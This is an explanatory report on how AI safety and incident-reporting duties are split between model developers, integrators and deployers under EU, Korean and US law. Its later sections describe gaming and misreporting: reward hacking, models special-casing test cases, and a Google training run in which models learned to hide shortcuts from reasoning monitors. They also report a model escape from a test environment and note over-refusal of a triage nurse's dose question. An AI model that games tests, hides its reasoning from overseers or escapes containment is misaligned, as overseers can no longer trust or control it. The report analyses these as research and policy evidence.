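# How safety and reporting duties for high-impact AI are divided between developers and deployers

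## The AI value chain and the duties in question

Most AI products pass through several organisations before they affect anyone. One company trains a general model, another builds that model into a product for a particular purpose, and a third uses the product on its patients, customers or employees. The AI value chain (or supply chain) is the sequence of organisations that supply, train, modify, integrate, distribute and use a model. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed laws that require some of these organisations to make AI safe and to tell the authorities when it goes wrong. Some laws bind developers, the organisations that train AI models or build AI systems. Others bind deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, and some bind both.

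For example, a laboratory might train a general model that can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. A software firm pays to use the model and builds it into a triage product for hospitals. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the product suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. A hospital buys the product for its emergency department. The laboratory is the developer of the model, and the software firm is the developer of the triage system. The software firm is also an integrator, because it builds another firm's model into a product. The hospital is the deployer. The patient had no part in building or choosing the system, and may not know that AI affected how long they waited.

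### From chip makers to patients

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI value chain into seven stages, the first of which is the design and manufacture of specialised chips. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of these chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced ones, and ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing power to those who do not own enough. Data suppliers gather text and images from the web or pay people to label examples. Governments regulate these early suppliers, for instance through export controls on chips, but duties to build AI safely and to report incidents fall mostly on organisations later in the chain.

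The next company in the chain trains the model. The data, staff and computing power for a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so few companies attempt it. The company may then sell access directly or through a cloud provider, or put the model on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that sell services such as fine-tuning, monitoring or deployment to others.

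Many firms change a model before they use it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term downstream developer for anyone who modifies another actor's model, from an individual to a large corporation. Such firms exist because the companies that train general models rarely have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field, including health care. If the software firm trains the laboratory's model further on old triage records, it becomes a downstream developer as well as an integrator. The deployer comes after the integrator, and could be a hospital, a bank that scores loan applicants, or an employer that screens job candidates. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use the term recipient for the person at the end of the chain, who experiences the result but has no part in producing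 it.

Writers on the subject define "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the hospital a "user". Curl and Rozenshtein's "application deployers" are likewise mostly firms that sell products built on models. In the EU's AI Act and in this report, the deployer is the hospital.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records dealings between some 9,700 organisations and other actors, extracted from news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. These dealings look more like a network than a chain. ByteDance, for instance, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Large companies also hold several positions at once. Google rents out computing power, owns a vast store of data in YouTube, trains models and sells applications built on them. Legal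 duties therefore have to attach to roles, and one company may carry the duties of several roles.

In the same data, the most connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the recorded relationships, and concentration is greatest in computing hardware and models. These figures count reported deals, not revenue, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so small firms far from those providers in the network are surely undercounted. Even so, the overall concentration is hard to doubt. A rule for developers of the most capable models would apply to a handful of companies, while one for deployers would cover hospitals, banks and employers everywhere.

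AI supply chains vary in length. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that an organisation builds for itself, systems that rely on another company's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer. It also gives a medical example slightly more complicated than the triage one. A developer sells a hospital a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool includes another company's voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' spoken comments, so the hospital depends on two developers for one product.

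### What each actor can see and change

Who can prevent a failure depends on who can inspect or alter the part that failed, which is partly a technical matter. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and several laws use it to decide which developers they cover. The developer then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Much of a model's tendency to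 refuse dangerous requests comes from this later stage.

An AI system consists of one or more models and the software that makes them usable. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The software firm in the example can shape its system in several ways, including two that leave the model's weights unchanged. It can write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions sent to the model along with whatever the nurse types, such as an instruction to treat chest pain as urgent unless a doctor has ruled out a heart problem. It can also add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it consult a patient's record or carry out a task in several steps.

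Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and it is often joint work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that adapt OpenAI's models using their own legal data and expertise, while OpenAI supplies the model and the computing power.

How much a later actor can do with a model depends mainly on how it gets the model. Many laboratories keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change.

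| How the later actor gets the model | What it can see | What it can change | What the laboratory can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a finished product, like the hospital | Results, instructions for use, any logs the product keeps | Who uses the product, on which patients, and whether a nurse checks the result | Update or withdraw the model behind the product, if it hosts the model |
| Through an API | Its own requests and the model's answers, plus published documents | The system prompt, the scaffolding and the filters around the model | Watch for misuse, update the model, cut off a customer |
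| Through the laboratory's fine-tuning service | Its own training data and the altered model's answers | The weights, but only by way of the data it supplies | Screen the data, or refuse to run the altered model |
| As open weights | Every weight, though often not the original training data | Anything, including the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests | Publish a better version, but not recall the copies |

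Suppose the triage product rates a woman with an unusual heart attack as a case that can wait. The laboratory's data may have contained little about her symptoms, the software firm may have fine-tuned the model on records from a hospital with few patients like her, or the hospital may have stopped having nurses check the ratings on busy nights. The hospital sees the harm but not the data, while the laboratory may know that its model is weak on rare symptoms but not that an emergency department relies on it. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture. Suppliers keep some of what they know about risks confidential, and they are unaware of other risks. Still others arise only when parts from different suppliers work together, so no one could have found them by examining one part alone.

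Information therefore has to pass between the parties in the chain. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how this works under EU law. The laboratory documents the model's limits for the software firm, which uses this to write instructions for the hospital. The hospital keeps the system's automatic logs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Brown adds that a deployer that spots a fault needs a way to tell the supplier best placed to fix it. The patient may be the first to notice a fault but usually has no such channel.

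### Two duties, and how they differ from liability

A safety-by-design duty is a duty to assess and reduce risks while building a model or system, before harm occurs. To meet it, the laboratory might test whether the model gives useful help to someone who wants to make a weapon. The software firm might run the triage product on thousands of past cases and compare its ratings with the patients' outcomes.

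A reporting duty requires someone to give an authority specified information, especially about incidents. A report cannot help a patient who has already waited too long, but it is useful because other hospitals may have bought the same product. An authority that receives reports from several hospitals can see a pattern that would look like bad luck to any one of them. Telling a supplier about a fault is separate from reporting to an authority, although the supplier may need to know about the fault before it can make its own report.

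Liability, by contrast, makes someone pay for harm after it happens. The patient or her family would sue the hospital, the software firm or the laboratory, and would normally have to show that she was injured and that the defendant was legally responsible. An organisation can breach a safety or reporting duty without anyone being injured. For example, a laboratory that skips a required test has broken the law even if the model works perfectly.

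The line between duties and liability is less sharp in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein sort policies into those that prevent harm, such as required testing, and those that respond to it, such as incident reporting. They count liability as partly both, since the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. They also list under liability a provision of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that lets the state's attorney general sue developers that fail to report safety incidents or to follow their own safety frameworks. That provision seems better described as enforcing a duty, because the state brings the case and can do so over the failure to report alone.

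### Two classes of risk

State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein criticize the press for calling all of them "AI legislation". Their main example is a pair of well-known statutes with almost nothing in common. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, deals with biased automated decisions, while SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

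Bad decisions about individuals arise when AI is put to a particular use, such as when a triage product assesses a patient incorrectly or a screening tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her age. The model may be ordinary, and whether an error does damage depends on the setting. A weak summary of symptoms is harmless in a classroom exercise but dangerous in an emergency department.

A very capable model could cause large-scale harm even if no hospital or other customer ever used it. It could help someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or it could escape its operators' control. In July 2026, according to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident involved a developer and a victim, but no integrator or deployer.

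"High-impact" can refer to AI systems or to the models they run on. South Korea's AI law uses the term for systems in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The EU's AI Act calls such systems "high-risk". It uses "high-impact capabilities" when defining the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The triage product could be high-impact in the Korean sense while running on a model that falls far short of high-impact capabilities in the European sense.

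The two classes partly overlap. If a thousand hospitals use products built on one model, a single weakness in that model can cause a small but steady flow of bad decisions at each hospital, and no hospital would see more than its own. The distinction still affects who can act. The hospital can notice that its nurses have stopped checking the ratings, but it can do nothing about a model's knowledge of pathogens. The laboratory can address that knowledge but generally can't see whether the nurses are checking.

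For many harms, several actors could have taken precautions. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine an AI system that gives false but plausible medical information to someone who then relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the firm that built the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people disagree about which precaution is cheapest or works best, but a legislature that wants to impose duties still has to decide which actor should owe which duty, and for which class of risk.

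## Who counts as a developer and who as a deployer

A company's duties under an AI law depend on which of the law's definitions it fits, and these often differ from everyday usage. The EU's AI Act calls developers "providers", a term that also covers some organisations that have written no code. South Korea's law has a role that sounds like "deployer" but mostly covers software firms.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

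The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's official definitions of provider and deployer. A provider can be a person, a company or a public body, and it either builds an AI system or general-purpose model itself or has someone else build it. It must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is part of a "personal non-professional activity". The marked-up text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

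"Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. A hospital that builds its own triage system and starts using it is therefore both provider and deployer, although it sells nothing. Under these definitions, only systems can be put into service, so a laboratory becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. Models that never leave the laboratory are therefore a difficult case.

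The Act uses one definition of "provider" for both the laboratory that trains a general-purpose AI model and the software firm that builds a triage product with it. The laboratory is the provider of a model and the firm is the provider of a system, so any statement of a provider's duties has to specify what it provides. The firm is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a system provider that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other products. Models still in research or prototyping before release do not count. A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

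This double meaning came from a late addition. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a study with funding from the Future of Life Institute, Engler and Renda (2022) examined the Commission's first draft, from 2021. The draft assumed that a single provider sells a finished system to a "user", the word that later became "deployer", and it did not mention general-purpose models. They described seven common arrangements, several of which did not fit the draft well. In one, a contractor builds a fraud-detection system into a bank's software. The contractor never markets a system, so the bank becomes the provider of something it did not build and may not fully understand. Engler and Renda warned that firms might sell contract work instead of products to avoid the Act's requirements.

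Lawmakers later added models to the definition, but a body that commissions a system can still be its provider, so the contractor's position looks much the same. Article 25(4) helps the bank because, for high-risk systems, it now requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

### South Korea's two kinds of operator

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, divides "AI business operators" into two kinds. The term covers companies, organisations, individuals and public bodies that do business in the AI industry. An AI development business operator develops and provides AI. An AI utilisation business operator uses AI provided by a development operator to offer its own AI products or services. The Act separately defines a user, who receives such a product or service, and an affected person, whose life,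 physical safety or basic rights it significantly affects.

A utilisation operator is much closer to the software firm than to the hospital. A hospital that buys a finished triage product receives an AI product rather than supplying one, so on a plain reading it is a user, and the patient is an affected person. (A hospital that offered patients its own AI service might well be a utilisation operator.) The Korean duties fall mainly on business operators, so translating "utilisation operator" as "deployer" wrongly suggests that Korean and European hospitals are in a similar position.

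### Finer divisions of the chain

Teichmann names four actors: foundation (or general-purpose) model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The first three divide up the role of provider in the EU's AI Act, and the scheme's main advantage is that it puts fine-tuners in a separate category. Under the Act, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a model provider, depending largely on whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. If it becomes one, its obligations cover only its own modification, according to *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the law firm CMS.

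The software trade group BSA distinguishes three roles in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. Developers include companies that train models and companies that make complete AI systems. Integrators build a model into an application, with or without fine-tuning it first, and deployers use the result. BSA justifies this division on the grounds that each company, as in the triage example, can see its own part of the work but little of the rest.

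BSA's members, which include Microsoft and Salesforce, sell software to other businesses, and many of them are integrators. Under the AI Act, an integrator that builds a high-risk system is its provider and carries the heaviest duties. A separate legal category for integrators would make it easier to argue that their duties should be lighter. BSA recommends that responsibilities fit each role but doesn't list what an integrator should have to do. Its description of what each party knows is still broadly right. Teichmann also separates integrators from model developers but, like the Act, treats integrators as full providers of their systems.

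| Actor in the triage example | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Teichmann | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trains the general model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI development business operator | Foundation model provider | Developer |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model | Provider of a model, if the change is large enough | No separate role | Fine-tuner | Integrator, if it also builds the application |
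| Software firm that builds the triage product | Provider of an AI system | AI utilisation business operator | Integrator | Integrator |
| Hospital that uses the product | Deployer | User | Deployer | Deployer |

In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer use "deployer" for firms that adapt a model, as Reed and colleagues do, and regard the distinction between developer and deployer as a spectrum. Defining more roles describes the chain more accurately but gives companies more boundaries to dispute. A statute can get much of the benefit with fewer roles if it attaches different duties to models and to systems. The AI Act does roughly this, which is why it can manage without a separate integrator role.

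### How a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation's role can change after a product is on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, which includes the 2026 amendments, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
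- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which may be a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the 2021 draft, as Engler and Renda read it, a firm that rebranded a system would instead have become a provider alongside the original one, and both would have carried the duties.

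The original provider must still help its successor. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may therefore not know that it has a successor.

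Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department begins using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

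Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Either change could affect who gets an interview. Much depends on what the vendor foresaw in its initial assessment, so the more changes it assesses in advance, the fewer are likely to create new duties for its customers. Schnurr wants the Commission to keep routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others supported the Centre on Regulation in Europe series that includes his paper. These companies would benefit from a narrow definition, although the periodic check would add to their burden.

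Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. There is no sign that either set had appeared by early December. On 19 May, the Commission released related draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Guidelines on transparency followed on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on a draft template that certain deployers will use to assess effects on fundamental rights.

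The Commission has some time left before the rules apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, follow on 2 August 2028.

### Five test cases

Suppose a bank buys a finished chatbot and puts its own name on it. If the chatbot only explains card fees and opening hours, it isn't high-risk, so the rule on branding doesn't apply. The bank is a deployer and the vendor remains the provider. If the chatbot also assesses whether customers are creditworthy, it is high-risk, and the bank becomes its provider by branding it.

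The Act is less clear about a chatbot that is partly bought and partly made to order, such as one the vendor connects to the bank's accounts and adapts to its products. At some point the bank has "had a system developed" and is a provider under the basic definition, even if the chatbot is not high-risk, but Article 3 does not define that point. The branding rule is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so the vendor can agree to do a provider's work. It is uncertain whether a regulator could still hold the bank responsible if the vendor did that work badly.

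The second case is a firm that uses a laboratory's model through an API, writes a system prompt, and connects the model to a calendar, a database and an email account. The result is an agent, a system that can plan and carry out a task in several steps. The firm has not changed the model's weights. According to Hacker and colleagues, prompting a model or giving it documents to consult arguably does not modify it, so the firm would not become a model provider. They add that such firms would owe only the lighter duties of a deployer. That last point seems wrong for a firm that sells its agent, because a firm that integrates a model into a new system and markets that system under its own name is the system's provider.

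In Schnurr's version of this case, a company sends job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. He concludes that the company is the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it made no technical changes to the original. It is less clear when writing a prompt amounts to building a system. An office manager who types standing instructions into a purchased assistant has probably only configured it, but the Act sets no minimum amount of engineering. An agent with a broad task and access to a company's files might also start comparing job candidates without anyone having decided that it should. Schnurr considers the purpose rule, which was written for people who choose a new use, poorly suited to this situation.

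A cloud host that only rents out computers does not fit any of the Act's main roles, because it does not develop the AI system, market it under its own name or use it under its own authority. The closest provision requires written agreements with suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. If a host's servers form part of the triage product, the software firm probably needs such an agreement with it. The provision does not specify how closely a supplier must be connected to the system. For example, a company that supplies a data centre with electricity also provides a service, though the provision was presumably not meant to cover it.

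Many cloud companies also sell access to other companies' models from a catalogue. A firm in the supply chain that "makes an AI system available" in the EU is a distributor, unless it is already the provider or importer. The definitions of distributor and importer refer only to systems. On a literal reading, a host that resells a finished chatbot can therefore be a distributor, but a host that resells only the underlying model cannot. In either case, the laboratory usually remains the model's provider, because it developed the model and supplied it for distribution. It is less certain who the provider is if the host sells the model under its own brand. The host did not develop the model or have it developed, and Article 25's branding rule covers only high-risk systems.

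Suppose a hospital has no triage product and uses a general assistant instead. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If its managers write a protocol that tells nurses to enter symptoms and follow the assistant's rating, they have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The hospital then becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer, and it needs information about the model that only the laboratory has. But the laboratory has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Schnurr notes that the separate provision on written agreements contains no such exception, and that it is unclear whether the laboratory could still owe help under that provision.

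The hospital case is harder if there is no protocol and nurses on a busy night start asking the assistant which patient looks worse. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so it is odd to say that nurses modify it. Hacker and colleagues summarise the rule as applying when someone uses general-purpose AI for a high-risk activity, which would cover the nurses. But the Act requires a change of intended purpose, which suggests a decision by the hospital. Schnurr finds the same uncertainty where HR staff ask an assistant to summarise CVs before ranking candidates themselves, and warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers. With a high threshold, however, a hospital could avoid a provider's duties by never writing down what its nurses do. A sensible test might be whether managers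 knew of the practice and let it continue, but the Act contains no such test.

In the last case, a laboratory offers its own assistant directly to the public, which makes it the provider of both the model and the system. It is also its own downstream provider, because the definition includes a company that integrates its own model. A self-employed physiotherapist who asks the assistant about a client's chest pain is a deployer, but someone who asks about chest pain at home is not, because that use is personal.

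It is unclear whether the laboratory is also a deployer here. It runs the assistant on its own computers, and arguably uses the system under its own authority to serve customers. The more natural reading is that the laboratory supplies the system and the customers use it. On that reading, there is no deployer when a person consults the assistant at home. No hospital or nurse is there to catch a wrong answer, so only the laboratory's duties can protect this person.

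## The case for placing duties on those who train models

The case for giving laboratories duties goes well beyond people who use an assistant at home. It applies even when a software firm and a hospital stand between the model and the patient, and it has five premises:

1. Training creates some of a model's dangers.
2. Only the organisation that trained the model can see those dangers well and change them.
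3. One repair by that organisation protects everyone who uses the model.
4. The organisation can foresee the general kinds of harm.
5. It profits from the model and can bear the cost of precautions.

Where all five hold, the law should require the laboratory to look for the danger and reduce it before harm occurs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this case. It proposed that developers of the most capable general models assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The rules would have bound their employers, though large companies could also absorb the cost more easily than new rivals.

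### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, held that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The cost of an accident should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could avoid it most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) turned this into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. The court decides which party was better placed to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, and to act on the answer, without having to work out which precautions were worth taking. A legislature that imposes a safety duty has to know more than this, because requiring a particular safety test means deciding that the test is worth its cost.

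Suppose the model behind the triage product underrates unusual heart symptoms. The laboratory could correct the weakness for $4 million. Otherwise, each hospital would need to spend $10,000 on extra checks to catch the same errors. If 1,000 hospitals use the model, their checks cost $10 million in total and the laboratory is the cheaper avoider, but if only 100 use it, the checks cost $1 million and the hospitals are the cheaper avoiders. In general, the laboratory is the cheaper avoider when C < nc, where C is the cost of correcting the model, c is the cost of each hospital's checks and n is the number of hospitals.

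These invented figures rest on the assumption that either precaution would be enough, but the cheapest result often combines some care from each party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, drawing on the economics of accidents, that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party the rules leave without exposure will tend to spend too little on preventing it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), scholars increasingly agree, with some caveats, that frontier developers can avoid the harms their models cause at a lower cost than anyone else.

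Teichmann divides duties by four principles. Under the control principle, whoever designs or operates part of a system answers for that part. Under foreseeability, a duty falls on whoever can reasonably anticipate the harm, and under capability, on whoever has the skill, access and money to act. Under benefit, those who gain from AI should carry a matching share of the burden. Control and capability support the first three premises, foreseeability supports the fourth, and the fifth combines benefit with capability.

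Control, foreseeability and capability make a harm less costly to avoid, so they usually point to the same party as Calabresi's test. Benefit is a principle of fairness and may point to a different party, because a company can profit from a risk that someone else could remove at much lower cost.

### Dangers that arise in training

A model develops abilities as training reduces its errors, without developers programming each one. Anderljung and colleagues note that overall error tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the first premise depends only on the weaker claim that a model can develop a dangerous ability that its developer did not choose and may not notice without testing.

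Training can also produce unwanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common method in the later stages, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Graders are imperfect, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a grader that checks only whether a program passes certain tests will give full marks to code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers, even if the code does nothing useful.

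Models that learn to cheat in training may also behave worse elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues found some of the same effect in their own training runs. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* includes a report from OpenAI that one of its models showed no such spread in a subset of the same tests, but that model rarely succeeded in cheating, so it may have had little to generalise from. The spread seems to depend on details of training that nobody fully understands, but the cheating arises in training whether or not it spreads.

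Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object that a model is not safe or unsafe on its own. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link, and so might an ordinary office email. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concerns biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

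*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is right about a large class of misuse, but its claim is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor say the claim applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, where a model can go wrong without a malicious user, and they make exceptions for content such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. O'Keefe also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

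A better reply distinguishes harm from capability. Whether a cyberattack does damage depends on the target's defences, but a model's ability to carry out the steps of an attack depends on the model and its tools, so a laboratory can test for it before anyone attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor want such tests, as an early warning to the people who run the defences. They prefer outside testers because a developer that found a danger it could not remove would have to admit that it knowingly released a dangerous model, which gives it a reason not to look. Their objection therefore weakens the case for requiring developers to make misuse impossible, but does little to weaken the case for requiring them to test with outside help.

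### Faults that customers cannot trace

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, collected public comments on who should be accountable for AI. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reported that developers have "privileged knowledge" for documenting their models and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Google's October 2026 account of its Gemini 4 Argon model gives a good example of such knowledge.

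Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the company's full safety report. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the suspicious features are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

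To check the cause, Google looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention them. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon has the same fault.

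If a similar mistake had affected a released model, a customer could hardly have traced it. Suppose the software firm asks the model to speed up part of the triage program while keeping all its tests passing. The model adds special cases for the patients in the test file. The tests pass, and the model's written reasoning contains nothing about them. A careful engineer might still find the special cases, but would not know whether they came from the firm's own prompt, a gap in the training data or the way the laboratory graded the model. To find out, the engineer would need earlier versions of the model, records of the rewards, and a second training run without the penalty.

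Ordinary monitoring would also have misled the customer. A customer that counted mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning would have seen them fall by more than half and might reasonably have concluded that the model had become more honest.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* is another investigation that outsiders would struggle to repeat. It traces much of Gemini's behaviour on safety tests to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which the model learns from examples of good answers. Besides laboratory tests, it used 50,000 anonymised prompts from people using Google's free service, which gave it a view across many users that no single hospital has.

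Developers also have more ways to change a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, sorts the methods into three layers: choosing the training data, altering what the model learns from it, and placing safeguards around the finished model's inputs, outputs and actions. Integrators mostly cannot use the first two. The paper also warns that each layer fails in characteristic ways when used alone, so a developer that trains its model carefully still needs the outer safeguards. Teichmann gives the example of a language model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set. The developer can detect this and reduce it by adjusting the training, while a deployer can do far less.

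However, the word "only" in the second premise is too strong, because outsiders have found things that developers missed. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Users also worked out that a model solves problems better if told to reason step by step. Golechha and colleagues studied reward hacking without access to a commercial laboratory's training runs, and published their code and some of their models so that others could do the same. Researchers with the weights and enough computing power can learn a good deal. The trainer's advantage is in tracing a fault to its cause and then removing it, but it has to investigate to do so. Google measured the effect of its mistake because it went back and analysed an old training run. A duty to investigate would matter most for a laboratory that did not want to.

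### One repair for every user

A laboratory that serves its model through an API can correct a weakness once for every customer. Otherwise, each downstream firm has to find and fix the weakness itself. Williams and colleagues doubt that voluntary guidance would reach enough of these firms, because they are so numerous, their numbers are growing quickly, and many have few resources. The large number of firms also makes the third premise strong here, just as it makes n matter in the calculation above.

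A developer can repair only the copies of a model that it controls. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and gave its weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Soon afterwards, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues cite these cases to show how quickly capabilities spread through leaks, imitation and open release. For the third premise, this means that a developer protects every user most reliably if it finds the danger before anyone else has the weights.

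Upstream repairs can also do widespread damage. If the laboratory trains the model to refuse questions about lethal doses, it may prevent some poisonings, but the model will also refuse the triage nurse with an overdose patient. Such refusals count toward C, the cost of the repair, and they increase with the number of users, as the benefits do. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, which is more extreme, a model that refused to write emails would be nearly useless to an office. Upstream repair therefore makes most sense for faults that no honest user wants, such as cheating on tests or underrating heart attacks. When an ability has good and bad uses, it is often better for the laboratory to restrict access to it than to remove it for everyone.

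### Foreseeable kinds of harm

The first and fourth premises are in some tension. If dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly in training, it seems unfair to require the developer to foresee them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects a common defence in court to be that an AI agent did something its developer could not have predicted. The paper replies that developers who confidently forecast the benefits of their products should not be able to plead that the harms were impossible to predict.

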